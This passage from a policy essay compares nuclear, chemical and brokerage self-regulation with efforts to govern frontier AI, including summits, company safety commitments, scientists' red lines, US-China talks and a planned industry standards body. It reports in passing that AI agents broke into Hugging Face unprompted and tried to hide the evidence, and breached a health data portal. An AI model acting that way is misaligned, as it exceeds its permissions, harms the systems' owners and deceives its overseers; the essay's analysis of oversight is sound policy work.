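The inspections have missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO, which had been inspecting plants for two decades, blamed the event partly on the plant's weak safety culture. It sent recommendations to every American nuclear plant, and its inspection teams later checked that each had carried them out.

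Secrecy also keeps safety information from the public. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found about a dozen cases over two years in which the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. INPO officials told the GAO that publishing INPO's reports would make utilities defensive and less candid, and would encourage them to aim only for the legal minimum. That is plausible, since Pate could hardly have written so bluntly in a public document.

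In 1982 the NRC also reduced one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991, however, GAO found no evidence that the agency was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's report on their plant, which gave the agency a second opinion, but they could not keep a copy or base regulatory action on it.

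### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. Nash observes that trade associations have taken on this kind of regulation only in industries that citizens and government distrust.

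The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme in the United States in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year, and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but for at least the first decade it never did.

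In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories had been required by law to file with the government since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. These members tended to be large and owned about a third of the facilities.

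A fair comparison had to allow for what each plant made and how big it was, so the researchers took three steps:

- They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amount of a spill that a company must report to the government. A pound of arsenic therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
- For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. The difference between that estimate and the plant's actual releases was its score.
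- They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving more weight to the larger ones, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants of the same kind and size. The gap was not statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for permanent differences between companies, but that test could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme had made members worse. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members.

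The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members kept cutting theirs at about the same pace as before. The programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

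The researchers' explanation is that some companies joined to shield themselves from criticism. A company with a bad record could point to its membership after an accident, and since nobody checked, it could fill in the forms without doing the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses a further difficulty, free riding, in which a company leaves the effort to others and still benefits from the industry's better reputation. *Policing Pollution*, an Australian study from 1994, had already found similar weaknesses in the programme.

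The public worried about pollution and accidents, whereas the association worried about the industry's reputation, which it could try to improve through public relations alone. AI developers could be tempted to do the same after an embarrassing incident.

Later research was more mixed. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published studies that tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by roughly two-thirds. A plausible reason is that companies had more reason to take the safety codes seriously, because their own accidents cost them much more than routine pollution did.

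In 2002 a representative of the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, answered the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). The association later required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes usually have both outside checks and some outside threat. He also cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme improve.

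The two economists' data end in 2001, before the certification requirement, so the data can't show whether the requirement worked. Certification should make it harder for a company to fake compliance. But the auditors certify that a company has the right procedures, and a company with good procedures can still pollute.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,250 American brokerage firms and 625,000 registered representatives, according to its *Serving Investors and Members* (2024). It writes rules, examines firms, monitors trading and punishes breaches of its own rules and of federal securities law. Its penalties are serious because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join, and there is no rival body, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public.

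The industry pays for FINRA, mainly through fees. A board of industry and public representatives approves its budget, and FINRA publishes an annual account of how it uses the money from fines (FINRA, *2026 Annual Budget Summary*, 2026). FINRA's chief executive told Congress that public members hold a majority of the board's seats and that member firms elect several of the others (Cook, 2023). The public majority limits the industry's control only if its members stay independent, and critics worry that their interests can shift over time.

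FINRA files each proposed change to its rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it, and the SEC approves or rejects the change. In January 2026, for example, FINRA proposed changes to two rules on how companies raise money. Three months later the SEC had not decided, and it opened formal proceedings on whether to approve them (SEC (2026)). The SEC also hears appeals from people and firms that FINRA has disciplined, and a federal court can review the SEC's decisions.

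Even with these powers, FINRA has missed major frauds. In 2009 a committee that FINRA had set up to examine its own record found that staff had not properly followed up several warnings about Allen Stanford, who stole billions of dollars from investors. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a member while he ran an even larger fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to examine. The committee found that FINRA's examiners had still missed some warning signs. The SEC, which oversees FINRA, failed to stop either man in time, so government oversight did not make up for FINRA's mistakes.

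Other critics object to how FINRA uses its power. Peirce, in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, argues that FINRA is no longer a self-regulator, because the government enforces FINRA's control over firms. Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* calls it largely unaccountable and blames its rules for part of the decline in small brokerage firms. In a survey of 363 readers whom FINRA regulates, 48% said it was doing a bad job of regulating brokers and 29% said a good one (InvestmentNews' *Finra*). In the same survey, 61% thought the SEC's oversight of FINRA was inadequate. The respondents chose to answer, and people seldom praise their own regulator. But the complaint about small firms matters for AI, where critics have raised the same suspicion.

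### What makes the difference

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to belong? | Not by law, but insurance is hard to get without it | Only to stay in the trade association | Yes, by federal law, to deal with the public |
| Who inspects them? | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Nobody; members assess themselves | FINRA's own examiners |
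| What happens to offenders? | Pressure from other chief executives, then appeals to the board, then suspension | Gentle pressure; expulsion is possible but unused | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Which government agency stands behind it? | The NRC, which can close a plant | None enforces the codes | The SEC, which approves rules and hears appeals |
| Does one member's accident harm the rest? | Yes, severely | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Less, because customers can move to another firm |

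Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of any single condition, but comparing them is still informative. Chemical companies knew that Bhopal had hurt all of them, which led them to start a programme but did not make members cut pollution faster. FINRA can discipline firms that have little shared interest in one another's conduct, because the law compels them to belong. To do so, it has had to become much more like a government regulator.

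INPO did well with less formal power, but in unusually favourable conditions. Rees stressed that the industry had few companies, that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and that regulation limited competition. A utility in Pennsylvania, for example, would not lose customers by teaching one in Georgia to run a reactor more safely.

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge it. At Peach Bottom, INPO was informed, and the NRC was the outsider with the power to punish. Neither succeeded alone, since the NRC had also complained for most of a year before the engineers came forward.

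### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

Frontier AI has fewer leading companies than nuclear power, so pressure among chief executives should be easier to organise. The companies also have some reason to learn from one another's accidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. INPO routinely organises this kind of learning for nuclear plants.

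But AI developers would suffer only some of the consequences of each other's accidents. A serious accident could bring restrictions on all of them, as the utilities feared after Three Mile Island. After a smaller one, customers might simply switch to a rival, which Philadelphia Electric's customers could not do. Competition would also make it hard to borrow inspectors from other members, because they would see a rival's trade secrets. An AI body would probably need its own examiners, as FINRA has. But the people with the right skills increasingly work for the developers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

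In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations noted that AI developers let outsiders test their models at the developers' discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. In September, however, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. This would be closer to the NRC's resident inspectors than to INPO's visits every two years, and so more likely to catch the equivalent of operators asleep at night. Evaluators would still need agreed measures of safety, and nobody has figures for AI training like those available for nuclear power and chemicals. INPO could count automatic shutdowns. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care only because the law made companies report their emissions.

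The biggest gap is in penalties. No American agency licenses training runs as the NRC licenses reactors, and developers do not need an insurer's approval to start one. A developer that received the equivalent of a 5 could carry on, as Everett did in 1986. The FINRA-style body that Hassabis has proposed might eventually make its review a condition of releasing a model in the United States. It could then penalise a developer by withholding approval for a release, but this would not affect models kept for internal use.

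## Reaching developers in rival countries: AI summits and scientific dialogues

The NRC could keep the Peach Bottom nuclear plant closed because it was in Pennsylvania. An American body that withheld approval for AI releases would have no such power over DeepSeek or Alibaba in China. No authority governs developers in both countries, so any limit that covers both depends on consent. Governments have sought it at a series of summits since 2023, scientists have held their own meetings, and in 2026 the American and Chinese governments began direct talks.

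### Four summits

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They set no limits on these models, but they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help to test new models before release.

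Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to do the testing, but developers were slow to give them access. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute anything like early access. Anthropic and OpenAI later let both institutes test some models before release.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Twenty-seven countries and the EU also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals due before the next summit. China attended but did not sign the countries' agreement. The next summit produced no shared thresholds.

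Expectations were still high that autumn, when Belfield (2024) predicted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that summits every six to twelve months would coordinate a system in which safety institutes tested the largest models. He hoped the summits would also develop safeguards for an international agency to monitor. Governments held summits roughly that often, but the later hosts wanted to discuss other topics.

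France used the Paris summit of February 2025 mainly to promote investment and AI for the public good. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", while the British government complained that the statement contained too little about national security and global governance.

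More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Its measures were voluntary and mostly concerned access to AI and its economic benefits. AI companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages, but neither promise affects training. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said his government rejected global governance of AI outright. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

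The summit texts gained more signatories as their requirements on frontier risk became weaker. Each host chose its own agenda, so we can't be sure that a stricter text would have driven countries away, but the American and British refusals to sign in Paris suggest that wording everyone will accept is hard to find.

Britain now plans to use its G20 presidency to build a smaller regulatory "coalition of the willing" on AI, according to The National. Such a coalition could move faster than a summit of 80 countries, but it would do little about Chinese developers unless China joined. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles to executives from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the guidelines are voluntary and are not intended to shape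 future regulation.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments deserve more attention than the declarations, because companies signed them and because they cover the development of models as well as their release. Each signatory promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, and monitor how close its models were to crossing them;
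- explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold;
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit.

In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. On paper, this would apply even to a model that a company never intended to release. But each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether it has crossed them, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments and other outsiders may advise on the thresholds but have no power to order a halt.

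Several groups have checked how well companies complied, mostly by reading what the companies published. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, though Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft. More than a third of the original signatories had therefore missed the deadline for publishing a framework. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the sixteen, and two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. None of the three was on METR's list.

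The frameworks were also poor by the standards of other industries. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn largely from established risk management. A company that copied the best feature of every other framework would have scored only 52%. The low scores suggest that the thresholds were too loose for an outsider to tell when a company had crossed one, though SaferAI's criteria were demanding and a low score for a document doesn't prove that a company behaves recklessly.

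The most public accusation of a breach concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published a detailed safety report about a month later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and no body existed to settle the dispute.

Competition also affects the frameworks themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Even so, such a clause makes one company's restraint depend on everyone else's, including that of companies in other countries that never signed.

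In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and calls voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest institutional design of the six, though the ratings are one person's judgement. Rost included the commitments because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice, which seems a fair description of the situation after Seoul.

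Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they have kept the central promise, because outsiders do not know what the companies found during training. Even a company's own leaders may not know what was found, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A promise to stop at a threshold does little if the people who would have to stop do not learn that the company has reached it.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made some similar promises by signing safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be more open about them, but they did not promise to abandon a model they could not make safe. Parallel promises are easier to obtain than a joint agreement because neither side has to sign the other's text, but they leave nobody responsible for comparing the two sets of commitments.

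### What Pugwash achieved

People who want scientists to act as a link between rival countries often cite the Pugwash conferences. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a Canadian village, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Seven were American, three were Soviet and one was Chinese. No Soviet scientist could travel without official approval, but the participants attended as individuals, so they could try out ideas that no government had to defend and report back to officials afterwards.

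Historians often credit the Pugwash conferences with contributing to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many inspections were needed to catch secret underground tests. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could stay on a country's territory without foreign inspectors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The scientists had narrowed the technical disagreement, but the two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, so they left underground tests out of the treaty.

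The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. At a conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences were dangerous because they would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet participants at first found it absurd that a defence could be a threat. Some changed their minds over the following years, at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that these scientists helped persuade the Soviet leadership.

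Both governments also had their own reasons. Missile defences were expensive, nobody was sure they would work, and by 1972 both countries wanted better relations, so it is hard to say how much the scientists added. If Evangelista is right, the scientists gave Soviet officials an unfamiliar argument, which took about eight years to have an effect. The participants were also well connected, since several of the Americans advised presidents and senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences could reach the Soviet leadership.

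### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first meeting with two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Another Chinese participant, Xue Lan, has led an expert committee that advises China's government on AI governance.

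When the group met in Beijing in March 2024, its members invoked the scientific cooperation of the Cold War and agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems:

- No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction.
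- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Prominent Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list this specific when their governments had agreed on very little. Most of the lines concern what a system can do, so a developer would have to look for these abilities during training, before the system caused any harm.

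The red lines are still much less precise than the two types of experiment that biologists put off in 1974. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to and tried to hide the evidence. Whether they crossed the fourth line depends on what counts as "serious" or "equivalent" harm, and whether they crossed the fifth depends on how consistent the deception has to be. The scientists named no one to decide whether a line had been crossed. At a later meeting in Shanghai, in July 2025, the group called for red lines that outsiders could verify, which suggests that its members saw the same problem.

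The dialogues have one clear disadvantage compared with Pugwash. In the 1960s the US and Soviet governments controlled their nuclear weapons, so a scientist only had to persuade officials. Private companies now make most decisions about training frontier models, and the best-known Chinese participants come from universities. A professor at Tsinghua may well influence Chinese policy, but would probably have less say over DeepSeek's next training run.

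### Official talks between the United States and China

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but hardly any further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

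The first round of US-China AI talks took place in the United States in September. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as part of wider trade consultations. This link to trade brought AI to the attention of powerful officials, but it also means that a trade dispute could interrupt the talks.

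Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House's announcement gave no starting date and left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Incidents like this can already cross borders. Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached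 a government health data portal there.

Triolo also noted that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. A government can't pass on a warning about an incident its own companies haven't reported to it. California's rules, for example, did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in.

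Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the agenda item closest to training. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main result on AI concerned its military use. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The governments had scheduled another round of talks for 27 November.

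The leaders have discussed how to use AI and how to warn each other when it goes wrong, but have not announced any limit on building it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. After the May meeting, a centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Both could be right, because dialogue can take years to produce an agreement, as Pugwash's arguments about missile defence did.

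In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI, especially with developing countries, and to coordinate national rules. The prospect of sharing those benefits gives poorer countries a reason to join. But the United States is unlikely to let a body based in China influence American training runs. Three days before Li's proposal, the Trump administration published a plan that included countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

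### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

American opponents of a slowdown argue that if US companies held back, Chinese companies would overtake them, leaving the world with the same dangerous technology and an authoritarian government in the lead. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reported that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. In September he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After Shenzhen he said that the two countries could build safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins", abbreviating his preferred term, "super intelligence" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

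The strength of the argument depends partly on the size of the American lead. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". McGuire said that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

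These estimates may not measure the same thing. Epoch AI compared released models. American companies also have unreleased models, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so their real lead may be longer. Trump gave no source for his figure and had a political reason to make it large. The gap in chips is probably wider than the gap in models, and Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips.

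Trump's estimate weakens the case against a short slowdown. If the lead is a year, American companies could lose three months and still be nine months ahead, even if Chinese companies did not slow down. If it is seven months, the same delay would use up nearly half of it. People who think the lead is small therefore have more reason both to fear a pause by American companies alone and to want China included.

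The delay might narrow the American lead by less than this simple subtraction suggests. As Denain and Wu noted, followers can reproduce the leaders' results cheaply once they know what works. Slower progress in the United States would therefore also slow Chinese developers, to the extent that they depend on American discoveries. But they also do original research, so the gap would probably still shrink.

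Another reply is that a lead is worth much less if the leader can't control what it has built. A Chinese government that lost control of an AI system would be in as much trouble as an American one, so both have a reason to be careful. Xi's remarks about human control are consistent with this, but they don't commit him to anything. He might also favour a slowdown because it would help China to catch up, as Trump suspects. Speeches alone would not let the American government distinguish these motives, so it would need a way to check what Chinese developers were doing.

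Some supporters of a slowdown want to protect the American lead in the meantime. Amodei proposes coordination among companies in democratic countries and strict limits on AI chip exports, with global agreements as a later aim. Chip limits could give American companies more time to work on safety, but they also make it harder to reach an agreement with China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

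Belfield would use chips as an incentive instead. Under his proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. He points out that many steps in making these chips depend on just one to three companies worldwide, so a few governments could enforce the deal. The agreement would offer China something in return for accepting outside checks, which no summit has yet done.

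But American chips would have to be worth accepting inspections for. The best chip that China can currently buy with an American licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent called it second-tier and said that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chips. Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them. The longer China works on its own chips, the less it would gain from accepting inspections to get American ones.

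## The standards body AI companies plan, and competition law

A limit that covers both American and Chinese developers looks years away. American developers could start sooner with a body of their own. They already have a loose one, the Frontier Model Forum, and since July 2026 some of them have been trying to set up a stronger one. Such a body could help them agree on how to test models, but it might break American competition law if it tried to slow their training runs.

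### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic announced the Forum in July 2023. They said it would advance safety research, develop technical evaluations and help companies and governments share information about risks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. TechCentral noted that by July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. Sharing this information is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

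The Forum publishes technical advice, but it has no power to inspect a member, delay a release or stop a training run. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that bodies like it solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set one up in response to public worry. The comment appears in 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, an American technology news site.

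### What Hassabis proposed

By mid-2026 developers had a commercial reason to want something more formal. In June, a few days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US government put export controls on both because Amazon researchers had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide overnight and restored them two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

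On 14 July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI, under federal oversight and modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. AI companies would provide most of the money. He said the funding would have to be substantial to attract good technical staff and pay for the compute that large-scale tests need. Most board members would be independent technical experts, and the rest would come from industry, government and the open-source community.

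The body would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks and updating them regularly. Any company with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab", wherever it was based and whether or not it released its models for download. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* quotes the practices Hassabis wanted the body to encourage in frontier labs, including strong internal cybersecurity, vetting of key staff and enough resources for safety research.

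At first, developers would voluntarily share a new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceived people, or tried to bypass its safety guardrails. It would update the tests every quarter, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests. Once the tests proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to release a frontier model in the United States. Developers would also work with the body to fix critical flaws that emerged after release (ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*).

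Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026. He expected companies to volunteer partly because the frontier label would be a "prestige kind of asset to have". A company might submit a model for the prestige, but prestige gives it little reason to accept a bad result.

The most ambitious part of the plan was a power to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). FINRA is a weak precedent for this, because it disciplines individual brokers and does not decide how fast the industry should develop new products. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that Hassabis wanted to find out whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are" (quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). That is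 a little harsh, since a model that failed a mandatory test could not go on sale in the United States. But the developer could still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

### From a federal plan to a private one

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, and the government briefly seemed likely to adopt something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. By 17 July the plan had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Claims Journal reported that it was still unclear how the regulator would get its money, which tests it would use and what the SEC would do.

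The White House drafted an executive order that failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use for training. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. Opposition from Meta and Nvidia made this difficult.

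Anthropic, OpenAI and Google carried on without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had been discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei's public call on 12 September for a slowdown. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days after his essay (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working title was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

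SAFA would have four main jobs, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*:

- support the outside organisations that test models before release;
- set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- work out what developers' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice;
- decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs.

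The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to test thoroughly.

It would be hard to find people for senior jobs who are both expert and independent. The list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR might need SAFA's approval as an auditor, and OpenAI would be one of SAFA's members. Barnes and Christiano both have good reputations in AI safety, and the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. But the field has so few specialists that most candidates will have ties to an organization SAFA is supposed to judge.

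SAFA had no confirmed launch by early December 2026, so it should be treated as a plan. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers had not been set out. Its membership rules were also undecided, and the companies did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind. He has said he will spend more time on policy (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026), which may help the plan.

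Critics of the plan have tended to overlook how much it changed when it lost federal oversight. In Hassabis's version, the government could eventually have barred uncooperative developers from the American market. SAFA on its own could at most expel or criticise a member. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, made the general point in July that under voluntary compliance, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He compared the proposal with international bodies for banking and financial crime, which he thought had worked because countries that ignored them faced real penalties.

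### Would it cover training or only release?

Both versions of the body deal mainly with the release of models. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer would submit a model when it was nearly ready for the public, after the expensive part of training was over. The test results might lead the developer to retrain the model or add safeguards, but they would come too late to prevent anything that happened during the training run.

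A 30-day review would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the main model involved was never meant for release. Hassabis published his plan the day after the attack ended, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Better internal cybersecurity might have helped, but his plan encouraged it only as good practice.

Two of SAFA's proposed jobs could extend further into training. Its rules for reporting incidents could cover what happens during a training run or an internal test, if the companies wrote them that way. SAFA might also interpret the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, including one not to develop a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their own thresholds. A common interpretation of that promise would be the closest thing yet to a shared limit on training, but it would also raise the most serious legal questions.

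### The White House Accord

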